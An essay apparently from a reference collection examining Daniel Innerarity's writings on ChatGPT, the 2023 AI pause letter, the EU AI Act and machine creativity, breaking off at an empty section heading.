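# Daniel Innerarity's newspaper columns on ChatGPT, generative AI and the digital public sphere

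## Who Innerarity is and how his columns fit into his work

Daniel Innerarity (Bilbao, 1959) is a Spanish political philosopher who writes about how democracies work in societies too complicated for anyone to understand as a whole. He is a professor of political and social philosophy, does research at the University of the Basque Country and runs the Institute for Democratic Governance (Globernance), according to Public Space's short profile *Daniel Innerarity*. His research post comes from Ikerbasque, a foundation the Basque government set up to attract scientists. He also holds a chair in artificial intelligence and democracy at the European University Institute in Florence.

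Innerarity came to AI through his work on democracy. *La transformación de la política* (2002) won Spain's national literature prize for essays. He then wrote books on indignation, Europe and political perplexity, followed in 2020 by *Una teoría de la democracia compleja*, his general theory of democracy under complexity. *Reseña de Innerarity* (Urteaga, 2026), a review of his later book on AI, also lists the Príncipe de Viana prize in 2013 and the national research prize for the humanities in 2022. His most recent honour is the Gold Medal of Navarre, which the regional government approved on 11 November 2026, according to Europa Press' *El filósofo Daniel Innerarity recibirá la Medalla de Oro de Navarra* (2026).

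*Daniel Innerarity, filósofo galardonado con la Medalla de Oro de Navarra* (Alejos, 2026), an interview marking the award, has as its headline his remark that we are paying very dearly for simplifying thought. A month earlier, at a festival in Pamplona, he had called the split between sciences and letters "diabolical" and asked the disciplines to cooperate on a complete picture of the technological world (Diario de Navarra, *Innerarity pide que las disciplinas cooperen para tener una "imagen completa"*, 2026). Both complaints recur in his writing on AI, where he usually argues that enthusiasts and alarmists alike oversimplify it.

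He writes opinion pieces for *El País*, *La Vanguardia* and other Spanish papers, and did so before ChatGPT existed. The publisher's author note in Innerarity (2020), the book on complex democracy, describes him as a regular contributor, and IHU (2021), a Brazilian site that republishes political commentary, introduced him as a columnist as well as a scholar. In the press he mostly writes *tribunas*, signed opinion essays of roughly a thousand words, usually by outside contributors, that express the author's views and not the newspaper's. A tribuna has room for one idea, an example or two and hardly any references. This suits a philosopher who wants to correct a public mood within weeks, but works less well when the correction depends on a distinction that takes ten pages to explain.

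### ChatGPT at its release

The mood he set out to correct began on 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI put ChatGPT on the web, free of charge. Anyone could type a question or an instruction and get an answer in fluent prose. In January, Letras Libres (2023) reported that the new language models understood instructions much better than Siri or Alexa and could answer questions, summarise texts or correct code. The same article said that expectations were probably inflated but that there would certainly be consequences. *La prensa española frente a la inteligencia artificial*, Ortega Garrido's linguistic study of how *El País* covered ChatGPT, notes that news reports, features, editorials, interviews and opinion articles followed immediately after the launch.

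ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a kind of AI that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. A program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make that token more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can plausibly continue almost any text.

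A model that only continues text plausibly is not yet a helpful assistant. It may respond to a question with another question, because that is often what comes next on the internet. OpenAI therefore added a second stage, in which people wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts from better to worse. It then trained the model further to give the kind of answer people preferred.

When a user types a request, the model computes probabilities for the first token of a reply. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, partly at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete. This explains three things that puzzled early users. The same question could produce different answers on different days. The first version of ChatGPT had no web access, so it could not check anything, and its information about events stopped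 in 2021. It could also present an invented book title as confidently as a real one, because a probable sentence can be false.

### His texts on AI by date

Innerarity's writing on AI since then has gone into newspapers, magazines, academic journals and books, often in more than one language. The main dated pieces, with what each maintains:

- 23 January 2023, a book chapter: Innerarity (2023), in *Las máquinas, las instituciones y la democracia*. A complex world forces people to trust machines, experts and institutions, and when that trust breaks, people want to take back control and do without intermediaries.
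- April 2023, the French magazine *Esprit*: Innerarity (2023), in *Moratoire artificiel*. The pause in AI training that an open letter had just demanded is impractical and might bring risks of its own.
- 31 May 2023, the Argentine daily *Clarín*: Innerarity (2023), a column. Civilisations decide what people may and must do by means of large divisions such as living and inert or human and non-human, and to draw these differently would change our rights and duties.
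- June 2023, in Portuguese: Innerarity (2023), in *O sonho da maquina criativa*. Whether AI can produce art is a fascinating and unsettled question, despite all the talk of replacing human creators.
- 2023, the magazine *La maleta de Portbou*, issue 60: Innerarity (2023), in *Un parlamento para los algoritmos*. The parliament of the title returns in the 2025 book, in a chapter on how to bring algorithms into political dispute.
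- 2024, the journal *Revista CIDOB d'Afers Internacionals*, issue 138: Innerarity (2024), in *Defensa y crítica de la gobernanza algorítmica*. As the title promises, both a defence and a critique of algorithmic governance, the use of automated systems to prepare or take public decisions.
- January 2025, the magazine *Diálogo Político*: Innerarity (2025), in *El gobierno de los algoritmos*. Standard procedures exist precisely to keep human intervention in decisions small, and anyone who opposes them to humane values should remember it.
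- 24 April 2025, the magazine *Ethic*: Silverio (2025), an interview that opens by asking whether the idea of lives ruled by algorithms leads to technological determinism.
- 28 September 2026, the journal *RECERCA*: RECERCA's *Democracia algorítmica* (2026), an issue on citizen participation and public opinion that he edited with Carlos Saura García and Patrici Calvo.

Only the *Clarín* piece is a newspaper column, and its theme is wider than AI. The others ran where he had more space, so they are better evidence of how he argues but weaker evidence of what newspaper readers in Madrid or Barcelona read.

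### The same argument in several places

Innerarity reuses his material freely. He wrote the six-page *Esprit* essay in response to the open letter of March 2023, within weeks of its call for a moratorium of at least six months on training the strongest AI models. Two years later, most of the essay reappeared, often sentence for sentence, in the introduction to *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* (Innerarity, 2025), under the almost identical heading "Una moratoria artificial".

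For the book's version, he cut the essay's topical parts: a British law of 1865 that required a man with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle, a jab at Elon Musk for signing the letter after dismantling ethics committees in his own companies, and a dry remark by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about the letter. These are the parts most like a newspaper column, and probably the ones a reader would repeat.

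In *Esprit*, the claim that a pause would swap some risks for others comes before the doubts about feasibility. The book also reverses this order, and now calls the exchange of risks the main argument.

In April 2023 Innerarity wrote that the European Commission had proposed an AI law nearly two years earlier. When he updated this passage for the book, he wrote that the law took four years to pass. It took closer to three, since the Commission published its proposal in April 2021 and the EU adopted the law in spring 2024. This small error doesn't affect his point that regulation on this scale is slow because many parties have to agree.

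The passages he left unchanged matter more. In both versions, he says that talk of a moratorium suggests AI has "completely exaggerated" capabilities. He formed that judgement in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was still new, and signed off the book in November 2024 without arguing the point again, although he did add that AI need not surpass us to cause problems. Citing the book for his view of AI in 2025 therefore risks attributing to that year sentences he wrote two years earlier.

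The larger change is in the passage's purpose. In the magazine, it was a complete opinion about a news event. Innerarity uses it in the book to reject the first of three possible responses to automated decisions (stop the technology, bind it with ethical codes, or examine it politically) before arguing for the third.

Other chapters have similar histories. The second takes its title from the piece on the creative machine, and the ninth takes both title and theme from the January 2023 chapter. That earlier chapter went online less than two months after ChatGPT's release, so he must have written all or nearly all of it before he could have seen the program. His theory of AI was therefore well under way before ChatGPT made the public want one. The tenth chapter opens its discussion of algorithmic governance in the same words as the abstract of the 2024 journal article, and shares a section heading,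 "from bureaucracy to algorithmic governance", with the *Diálogo Político* essay. Academics often reuse work this way, and it is not improper, but the three texts present one argument rather than three independent ones.

### What he means by a "critical theory" of AI

*Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* was published in March 2025 by Galaxia Gutenberg in Barcelona. On 26 November 2024, a jury led by the philosopher Victoria Camps had awarded it the third Eugenio Trías essay prize, which Galaxia Gutenberg runs with a research centre at Pompeu Fabra University. Innerarity wrote most of the book over four years in the Florence chair. Its fourteen chapters start with what kind of intelligence AI has, then move through automation and transparency to control, justice and parliament. According to Urteaga, Innerarity aims to develop a theory of democratic decision-making for a setting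 in which AI stands between citizens and decisions.

The book's title refers to the critical theory of the Frankfurt School, a group of German thinkers who from the 1930s on studied how societies that thought themselves rational dominated people. Innerarity finished the book at the school's home, the Institut für Sozialforschung in Frankfurt, where he worked in the former office of Theodor Adorno, one of its leading figures. He says he often wondered there what Adorno would have made of AI. He takes his summary of critical theory from Max Horkheimer, another leading figure, who said it declares that things need not be so.

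"Critical" in this sense does not mean hostile. Innerarity contrasts critique with exhortation. Codes of ethics tell developers to build responsible and humane systems; critique begins where those appeals stop, and looks for the structural conditions that allow people to do the right thing or prevent them from doing it. His example is the search engine. Suppose a company runs one that is transparent and discriminates against nobody. By the usual ethical criteria it is beyond reproach, yet a private firm still controls much of the public's access to information, and whether a democracy should accept that is a political question which the criteria never raise. (His target is ethics in the form of codes of conduct. Plenty of moral philosophers would say that concentrated power is their business too.)

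Innerarity thinks the ideology of the digital age is mostly thoughtlessness. People have stopped asking what kind of reasoning algorithms embody and whether there are other kinds. The older critical theorists looked for something hidden that keeps an unjust order in place, but in his view few people are concealing anything.

Innerarity asks under what conditions a society that uses a technology can still govern itself. He places automated decisions, such as those about benefits, in a long political history. States have counted, classified and standardised for centuries, Thomas Hobbes described the state as an artificial man, and bureaucracy was itself a way of making decisions less dependent on anyone's whim. People used to make decisions with the help of tools, he argues, but now they are handing the decisions themselves to systems whose results they cannot fully foresee. He does not assume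 that this is always a loss, and he wants to examine whether not needing to decide might be an advantage. In each case he asks, as he puts it, who decides when apparently nobody does, meaning what power people keep after they have automated.

This way of thinking about AI is demanding and can be frustrating. Innerarity says that philosophers ask what transparency means rather than supply solutions for securing it, and Urteaga, who admires the book, remarks that it raises more questions than it gives categorical answers. The introduction gives no threshold that an official could use to approve or refuse a particular system. Innerarity's defence is that legislators first need to work out what automation does to self-government, because otherwise they may write an enforceable law that addresses the wrong problem.

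## Against a pause in 2023, against acceleration in 2025

In *Esprit*, Innerarity answered the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the letter on 22 March, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Much of the dispute depends on its exact wording. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause "for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. They wanted a public and verifiable pause that included every key actor, and they wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories did not arrange it quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write common safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The signatories added that they did not mean "a pause on AI development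 in general".

Innerarity thought the signatories had good reasons for a pause but confused procedures. He accepted that discrimination, loss of control, insecure work and disinformation were dangers serious enough to make slowing down look sensible. He also saw that the main advantage of a pause was that legislators could write the rules before the research moved on. Some of his arguments against it applied to the letter as written, while others applied to a much broader ban that the signatories had expressly ruled out.

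### The man with the red flag

He begins with the British red-flag law of 1865, which, as he tells it, limited cars to four kilometres an hour in the country and six in towns. It took people some years to understand that drivers could control a vehicle at more than walking pace. The implication is that people can also control AI without slowing it down.

His figures are wrong. The Locomotive Act of 1865 set limits of four miles an hour (about 6.4 km/h) on public roads and two (about 3.2 km/h) in towns, as Osborne records in a note for an American college's history site. Innerarity changed the unit and gave towns the higher limit. The law first applied to steam-driven vehicles such as tractors, and only later to cars.

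None of this affects his moral, but the rest of the history does. UK Parliament's *Locomotive Act 1861* let drivers travel at ten miles an hour on the open road and five in towns. Parliament tightened the rules only four years later, then took another 31 years to exempt light vehicles, in UK Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*. Motorists celebrated with an "Emancipation Run", according to Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore*. Innerarity could have made more of the fact that a restriction written for heavy steam engines stayed in force for decades and held back a different machine.

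A more serious problem with the comparison is that the 1865 law governed how people drove on public roads and left engineers free to build a better engine. The letter's signatories wanted laboratories to stop building stronger models, while everyone could go on using the existing ones. Innerarity's own advice, to use AI systems with more care instead of slowing research, is much closer to the red flag rule than a moratorium is.

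His second historical comparison concerns a young man who killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. He writes that people treated this as something new, as if they had forgotten the suicides that followed Goethe's novel *Werther* in the eighteenth century. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), a set of answers to critics dated 31 March, cites what seems to be the same death as evidence that existing systems can already harm people, and the *Werther* precedent makes that harm less novel but doesn't reduce it.

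### Who would gain

A pause in the name of all humanity would still have winners and losers, and Innerarity has two suspicions about who they would be. The call might come from an "alliance of the losers", companies that had fallen behind and wanted the leaders to wait. Or it might favour the companies that already had large language models. These suspicions point in opposite directions and he doesn't choose between them. The letter's wording favours the first. Because the line lay at GPT-4, OpenAI's competitors could have gone on training up to that level while OpenAI stood still. (The institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up.)

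Elon Musk's signature especially bothered Innerarity, who found it frightening that some of the signatories might one day direct AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, its own staff wrote the letter after consulting the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several NGOs. The other signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign. This account does more to answer suspicions about the text than about Musk, who had given the institute ten million dollars in its early years and founded his own AI company, xAI, in the year of the letter. Still, his mixed motives are weak evidence about whether a pause was wise.

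### What would have to stop, and who could stop it

Innerarity's main objection is that a pause would replace some risks with others. He argues that delaying more intelligent systems is also dangerous, and that a pause might drive training underground, making largely open work opaque. The premise that this work had been largely open was already weak in March 2023, because OpenAI had published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, its training data and the amount of computation it had needed.

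The worry about secret training is still reasonable, and the institute answered it only partly. The signatories demanded a verifiable pause, but that would have depended on tools that the pause was supposed to give people time to build. They listed the tracking of large computing facilities among the things that policymakers still had to develop.

Innerarity also asks whether research or its applications should stop, and in which fields. He argues that halting work on AI in medicine, energy or climate would be a serious mistake, because it can save lives, save energy and help fight climate change. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the letter, which called for a pause only on models more powerful than GPT-4, not on systems such as those hospitals use to read scans. His further point that basic research serves many fields at once is stronger, since a more powerful general model might have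 helped doctors too.

Innerarity did not criticize the vague phrase "more powerful than GPT-4", though it was an easier target. The institute suggested measuring power by the amount of computation used in training, which most researchers regarded as a good substitute. But outsiders did not have OpenAI's figures, so they could not tell where the threshold was. The EU later set a threshold of this kind in its AI Act, which puts extra duties on companies whose models took more than 10^25 computing operations to train. The law that Innerarity presents as the realistic alternative to a moratorium therefore contains one workable answer to his question.

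Innerarity also doubts that a pause could be enforced. He calls a binding rule "unimaginable" in a fragmented world where states compete over technology, and thinks it naive to expect all programmers to switch off their computers for six months while politicians agree on rules. Yet his essay opens with Italy's data protection authority blocking ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. Blocking a service at home is far easier than halting the training of a model abroad, but the episode deserved more than a passing mention in an essay on whether states can stop AI.

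Innerarity says that the dominant companies have no reason to voluntarily accept a restraint that could endanger their position. This is true of a company that stops alone. The institute, however, was describing laboratories that might like a pause but fear that their rivals would carry on. A common commitment would remove that fear. Innerarity never considers this possibility, which is central to the disagreement about feasibility.

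Events over the next three years supported Innerarity's forecast that a pause would not happen. The Spanish technology commentator Dans (2026) wrote in *La pausa de la inteligencia artificial es una buena idea* that there had been no moratorium, no slowdown and not the slightest approach to an international consensus. Dans still thinks a pause is a good idea but doesn't expect one. Innerarity alternates between calling the pause impossible and calling it undesirable, and a correct forecast supports only the first claim.

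He also writes that real-life moratoria are difficult, partial and of doubtful effectiveness, but he discusses none. The signatories had named human cloning and the modification of inheritable genes as technologies that society had paused. The institute's favourite precedent was the Asilomar conference of 1975. Scientists had halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and at Asilomar they met government experts, prohibited some experiments and wrote rules under which the rest could resume. That pause was partial, as Innerarity would predict, but it worked. He could have pointed out that it involved a small scientific community rather than companies in a commercial race.

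### A grave threat and a short pause

In the essay, Innerarity asks how six months can be enough to neutralise the threat if AI might defeat human intelligence. He kept the passage almost unchanged in the 2025 book, adding a mocking question that amounts to "which is it, then?"

Innerarity's reading of the six-month pause works only if one drops the words "at least". The signatories also wrote that laboratories should develop powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable, and they set no date for this. The institute said that the necessary measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Innerarity describes the pause as time for a few technical improvements, whereas the signatories wanted new regulatory authorities, liability for harm and public money for safety research, among other things. He is right that a headline with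 a number in it is easy to read his way, and six months was a strange choice for a programme of that size.

In its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute no longer proposes a pause of fixed length. The statement, which has more than 134,000 signatures according to the institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in".

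His complaint about attention is harder to dismiss. He writes that extreme messages are more interesting than partial and provisional proposals, so talk of hypothetical catastrophe distracts people from existing problems. *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion piece by another writer published in *El País* on 3 May 2023, makes the same objection. It rejects "sensationalistic apocalypticism" and calls for intelligent regulation aimed at the abusive practices of powerful AI companies. It is unclear whether a Spanish newspaper also printed a version of Innerarity's essay.

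The letter gives this objection mixed support. Its questions begin with propaganda and lost jobs, then turn to nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The institute's answers to critics list discrimination, concentrated economic power and environmental damage among the harms that AI already causes, and note that the institute had supported the EU's AI Act. But Innerarity's claim is about what the public hears, and the question about nonhuman minds was always likely to reach more people than a request for auditing rules. Neither side offered evidence on whether attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other.

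This position rests partly on his view that people exaggerate extreme risk, which he holds in part because he considers human intelligence less threatened than they suppose. This objection has held up worst of all. The institute's staff had assumed that AI could match the best humans at almost any task, perhaps soon, while acknowledging that they might be wrong. Systems far stronger than GPT-4 followed within three years. For the book, he conceded that AI need not surpass us to cause problems. That is correct, but it is no reason to ignore the possibility that AI will surpass us.

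Innerarity's later texts show the same temperament. In an interview about the book, UOC's *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, he warns of "digital hysteria". In *El futuro de la democracia* (2026), he writes that people today tend to exaggerate the present moment, and complains that they talk of dangers when they should try to measure risks. The book has four chapters on technology and democracy, and none of their titles mentions superintelligence or extinction. Other philosophers have been much harsher. In Instituto Humanitas Unisinos' *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda* (2026), Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher of information, attributes theories of an AI apocalypse to disinformation, propaganda, interests and greed. Innerarity also suspected in 2023 that interests were involved, but he mainly accused the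 signatories of misunderstanding technology.

Innerarity did see one use for the letter, as a "rhetorical-performative act", by which he meant that publishing it made a wider public aware that something serious was at stake. The organisers took a similar view six months later. Although no pause had happened, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credited the letter with starting a global conversation about AI risk.

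### Repairs at sea

Innerarity illustrates his alternative with an image from the early twentieth-century Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who must repair their ship on the open sea because they can never bring it into port. Neurath was arguing against Descartes, who wanted to demolish all existing knowledge and start again from secure foundations. In Innerarity's version the ship is AI, which so many different actors develop that its evolution cannot follow a plan, and societies have to regulate it while it is developing.

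The comparison to repairing a ship at sea is persuasive as a description of regulation but weaker as an argument against the letter, because a crew that cannot reach port can still slow down while it works on the hull. The signatories wanted to halt one activity at the frontier of AI while everyone else carried on.

His practical example is the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, for most uses until December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards that companies needed were late.

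This history partly supports Innerarity's case against a pause. The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations, much like repairing a ship at sea. A six-month pause would also have been too short for that process. But under the proposed delay, the rules for high-risk systems would apply more than six years after the first draft, and he had called the EU the place where regulation was fastest and most effective. If regulation can't move faster than that, the signatories' complaint that AI was developing faster than its rules looks stronger than he allowed.

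### Haste against deliberation

Two years after the essay, Innerarity criticized the people who want AI to go faster. In the *Ethic* interview of April 2025, Silverio asked him whether anyone should still trust technology gurus who had once promised utopia and now defended systems with little respect for liberalism or the rule of law. Innerarity replied that some people, such as Musk and Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, had a "post-democratic" belief in technological solutions and thought that democratic values and procedures could not solve the world's great problems. He conceded that democracies handled climate change and inequality badly, but he did not think the remedy was to do without time, people and debate. He called technological accelerationism a threat to the democratic tradition and said that "we" must fight it. He also said that the old argument between right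 and left had become one between haste and deliberation.

Democracy needs the time because a democratic government is supposed to consider how its decisions affect people and their surroundings, and it can't learn this without hearing from them. Citizens also need time to think. In the same interview, Innerarity says that expressing preferences is not enough, because democracy is a space in which people reflect on what they want and on whether it is compatible with what others want. He sees this process as how a society finds out what would count as an answer, though accelerationists who think they already know the right one will see it as delay.

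His choice of examples fits poorly with his later work. In *El futuro de la democracia* he warns against blaming political trouble on the wickedness of particular men, and says that bad rulers can do great damage only where institutions are poorly designed. By that standard, Musk and Thiel matter less than the arrangements that let a few owners set the pace for everyone else, including those owners' power over public debate.

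Innerarity can consistently oppose both a pause and acceleration. In 2025 he defends the time that political decisions take, and a parliament can take that time without a pause in the technology, as the European Parliament did when it deliberated for three years while AI kept changing. He also makes much the same complaint about both camps, which is that each hopes one large measure will spare people the slow work of reaching agreement.

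The difficulty is the gap between fast technology and slow regulation, which he himself calls increasingly worrying. If deliberation takes time and the companies don't wait, they will have settled many matters before citizens finish discussing them. The pause was proposed to provide that time. He rejected it largely because competing states and companies would never agree to it, yet the same competition drives the acceleration he wants people to resist. An accelerationist could happily repeat his remark that delaying more intelligent systems is dangerous. In the 2026 book, he worries that societies might now make decisions they could not later change, which is very close to what the signatories feared.

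So the two positions are compatible as long as regulation keeps up reasonably well, but Innerarity says little about what to do if it doesn't. The Superintelligence statement would test his position better than the letter did. It doesn't raise the six-month puzzle, and it makes public support a condition, which a defender of deliberation should find hard to reject.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

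*Las grandes compañías de IA quieren echar el freno* (Cullen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk, who run rival companies, agreed that AI development should slow down. This complicates Innerarity's claim that dominant companies have no reason to hold back. Innerarity had distrusted Musk's motives for signing the earlier call for a pause, and later used him as an example of an accelerationist.

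Two rivals who agree on slowing down are closer to the situation the institute described in 2023, in which companies might welcome a brake if their competitors had to use it too, so their agreement doesn't refute what he said about a company that stops alone.

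## What he thinks ChatGPT can and cannot do

Innerarity's claim that the open letter exaggerated AI's powers depends on his own account of those powers. He never belittled ChatGPT as a product, and in *Esprit* he called its functions "fabulous". But he thinks people compare themselves with machines in the wrong way. In Urteaga's summary of the 2025 book, Innerarity sees human and machine intelligence as different and complementary more than competitive. He said much the same at the UN's economic commission in Santiago de Chile, according to Diario Digital's *Filósofo español aborda los peligros de las tecnologías digital y la IA* (2024).

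Innerarity uses "different" in two senses in these texts, and he often switches between them without warning. Sometimes he means a difference in performance, such as a machine being unable to write a certain kind of music or handle a certain kind of problem, and a good enough result would refute that claim. At other times he means a difference in whether anyone intended the result, whether anyone answers for it, and whether whatever produced it belongs to a society. Test scores can't settle those questions, at least not directly.

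### The creative machine

In *O sonho da maquina criativa*, which he finished in May 2023 and the Portuguese authors' society published, Innerarity writes that people who welcome machine art usually argue that nobody can tell it from human art. He thinks this repeats the mistake of the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether people who converse with it can tell it from a person. Passing the test shows that the machine resembles us in some property, but not which one. He adds that much of today's music is easy to imitate because our taste is simple. He takes Christie's 2018 sale of a generated portrait for about $400,000 as evidence about the market, not about art.

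Innerarity defines creativity in the strict sense as changing the rules. Programs extract patterns from existing works and recombine them, so people can ask for more Rembrandts, new Brahms quartets or an ending to Schubert's unfinished symphony. This adds more works without producing anything properly different. He grants machines this "weak" creativity and admits that much human art also stays within rules nobody questions.

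His best example is Beethoven, whose last works he had written about in a 1996 article. A program able to compose like Beethoven could have imitated whatever was predictable in him, but it could not have written the late works, because they broke with his earlier development. Similarly, when researchers trained a machine to paint like Rembrandt, it produced a rather arbitrary cross-section of his phases, not what he would have painted next.

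This argument is weaker than it looks. Innerarity writes that AI can't be creative because it can't predict a discontinuity, but Beethoven created his late style without predicting it. Software can easily produce surprises by picking tokens partly at random, so Innerarity's standard has to be surprise that is also worth having, and he gives no way of recognising that in a work of unknown origin. Very few people could meet his standard either, since nearly all working composers are also imitators compared with late Beethoven.

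His evidence was already old in 2023. The newest work he cites dates from 2021, and one of his main examples is a program much narrower than ChatGPT, which repaints photographs in the style of Van Gogh or Matisse.

He says little about whether a work needs an author. He recalls the dice game for composing waltzes that Mozart made famous, and the chance procedures that John Cage, Pierre Boulez and Iannis Xenakis used in the twentieth century. In such pieces the machine takes part in the composing but doesn't replace "the intentional act of the creators". So a work requires someone's intention, and no blind listening test could disprove that claim. Much generated art could also meet this requirement. A person who asks an image generator for forty pictures and keeps one has arguably performed an intentional act, and Innerarity doesn't say how much of the work the intention must cover.

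### Whether artists lose their place

Innerarity expects AI to help artists, not replace them. Programs can take over tedious jobs such as transposing a score for other instruments. They also let people with no great gift paint, compose or write, much as smartphones let everyone take pictures without replacing professional photographers. And if machines imitate everything that can be imitated, artists have a reason to try what can't be imitated. He thinks photography had this effect on painting. Once cameras could depict the world, painters became more interested in expression, and impressionism followed. He also passes on a suggestion that works by Mondrian or Rothko may lose value as AI makes new compositions commonplace.

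This is a good answer to whether art will survive, but a weaker one to whether artists will. He mentions that early photographs seemed to compete with painted miniatures, and he treats this as a misunderstanding that cleared up with time. But the miniature painters were right to see photography as competition, because it took most of their trade within a few decades. Painting gained the impressionists, but they were not the painters who had lost their trade.

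The streaming service Deezer has reported that fully AI-generated tracks make up a large share of its daily uploads but only a small share of its streams, and that many of those streams are fraudulent. Innerarity could say he expected this, with far more music being made while people go on listening to musicians. That reply is an inference from his essay, and it has two problems. Deezer keeps the tracks out of its recommendations, so their low share of streams partly reflects company policy. Innerarity has also written that the success of generated works counts against the public's taste more than in favour of the technology, so he can't consistently treat their unpopularity as evidence that he is right.

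### Common sense

When the interviewer for UOC asked him for the one key difference between human and machine intelligence, he answered that humans have common sense, "some more than others". He means the ability to grasp the context of a situation and fill in missing information. Machines can't do this, he said, and "everything has to be spelled out for them". The table of contents of his 2025 book lists common sense first among seven features of human knowledge, followed by reflexivity, implicit knowledge, inexactness, learning, economy and bodily intelligence.

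The remark about spelling everything out is wrong about ChatGPT. It fits older programs, which followed rules that a programmer had written out in full. People like ChatGPT partly because they can type half a request, with spelling mistakes, and still get what they meant. The model constantly fills gaps, and its first version filled some of them badly by inventing book titles. Knowing when to stop guessing is part of common sense, but it comes in degrees, and a later model can be better at it.

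His example comes from the Netherlands. He says an algorithm treated a mistake by migrants who knew little Dutch as fraud, and the benefits system turned them down, whereas a human would have understood immediately. He seems to mean the childcare benefits scandal, over which the Dutch government resigned in January 2021. The tax authority did use software to score applications for risk, but officials handled the files and demanded whole sums back over small errors, and for years judges upheld their strict reading of the law. Many people with common sense handled those cases but lacked the permission or the will to act on it, and a cleverer scoring program would not have given them either. Innerarity's method of looking for the structural conditions that stop people from doing the right thing explains the scandal better than his remark about common sense.

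Innerarity told Silverio that machines decide excellently when there is plenty of data, ambiguity and uncertainty are low, and the inputs and desired outputs are clear. Telos, Fundación Telefónica's magazine, also reports his view that machines work well wherever things can be measured. He thinks humans do better at "wild" problems, which have little data, a lot of ambiguity and several possible solutions. (He credits the term to "Robertson", probably meaning the economist Russ Roberts, who published *Wild Problems* in 2022.) Some of these problems, he says, require empathy, common sense and a view of the whole, however much data people collect.

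The argument is strongest where people disagree about what would count as a solution. A couple deciding whether to have children can read any number of statistics about other couples and still not know what they want. Innerarity relies on the same point when he denies that algorithms can take over political judgement.

He also argues that all data come from the past, so predictive systems are poor at anticipating breaks in how people behave. Humans have no data from the future either, so this gives them no advantage in accuracy. His real concern is freedom. He wants people to remain able to act differently from before, and he thinks a society that left everything to predictions would give up its capacity to change itself. That objection would apply even if the predictions were always right. But in the same interview he says that machines help little with "creative and inductive" tasks. This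 is a claim about performance, and an odd one, since machine learning is induction from examples.

He had been more careful before ChatGPT. In *La inteligencia de la inteligencia artificial*, Innerarity (2020) asked which properties of human intelligence AI could not yet imitate, and wrote of limits "that we are trying to overcome". He dropped the "yet" in his answer to UOC, although AI had by then come much closer to imitating human intelligence.

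### Digital hysteria and the chess champion

Innerarity uses "digital hysteria" to mean both wildly inflated expectations and disproportionate panic. He applies the term to people who expect software to replace politics as well as those who expect ruin. He offers his book as "an anti-anxiety drug for digital subjects".

Innerarity's claim that the fears are disproportionate is hard to reconcile with another passage in that conclusion, which Urteaga quotes. There he writes that AI's current development doesn't yet allow an assessment after the fact, only expectations and fears beforehand. If it is too early for an assessment, it is also too early to say that the fears are disproportionate.

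His better argument for calm comes from chess. After IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people revised their idea of what a difficult problem is, and in the essay on the creative machine he proposes revising the idea of creativity in the same way. In 2020 he had reported the view that Deep Blue was only a "supercalculator", but he found it more interesting that such machines make people redefine knowledge. It would follow that losing to a machine at one task is not a break in civilisation. People can go on doing the task, as they have with chess, although the loss changes what skill at it proves.

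Go fits his scheme too, although he doesn't discuss it in the essay. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, winning one game with a move that startled professional players. By Innerarity's definition this was still weak creativity, because AlphaGo didn't change the rules of Go. But this argument applies to one task at a time, so someone could repeat it after every human defeat without noticing how many there had been.

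AI's results in mathematics have made the list much longer. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, enough for a gold medal. Those problems were new to the models, but their setters already had the solutions. In 2026 AI systems also settled open problems, which nobody had solved before, so they could not have copied the solutions from past works. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that machines help little with creative tasks, at least if finding a new proof counts as creative.

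Going by his earlier texts, Innerarity would probably reply that mathematical problems are as well structured as problems can be, since a proof is either right or wrong. In 2020 he had already reported a division of labour in which machines handle "mathematisation" and people set goals and make value judgements. This inferred reply is partly fair, but it seriously weakens his position. He used to associate well-structured problems with routine, and some of the hardest creative work people do now turns out to be well structured. If he falls back on the strict definition, under which only changing the rules counts as creative, many great mathematicians weren't creative either.

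### Belonging to a society

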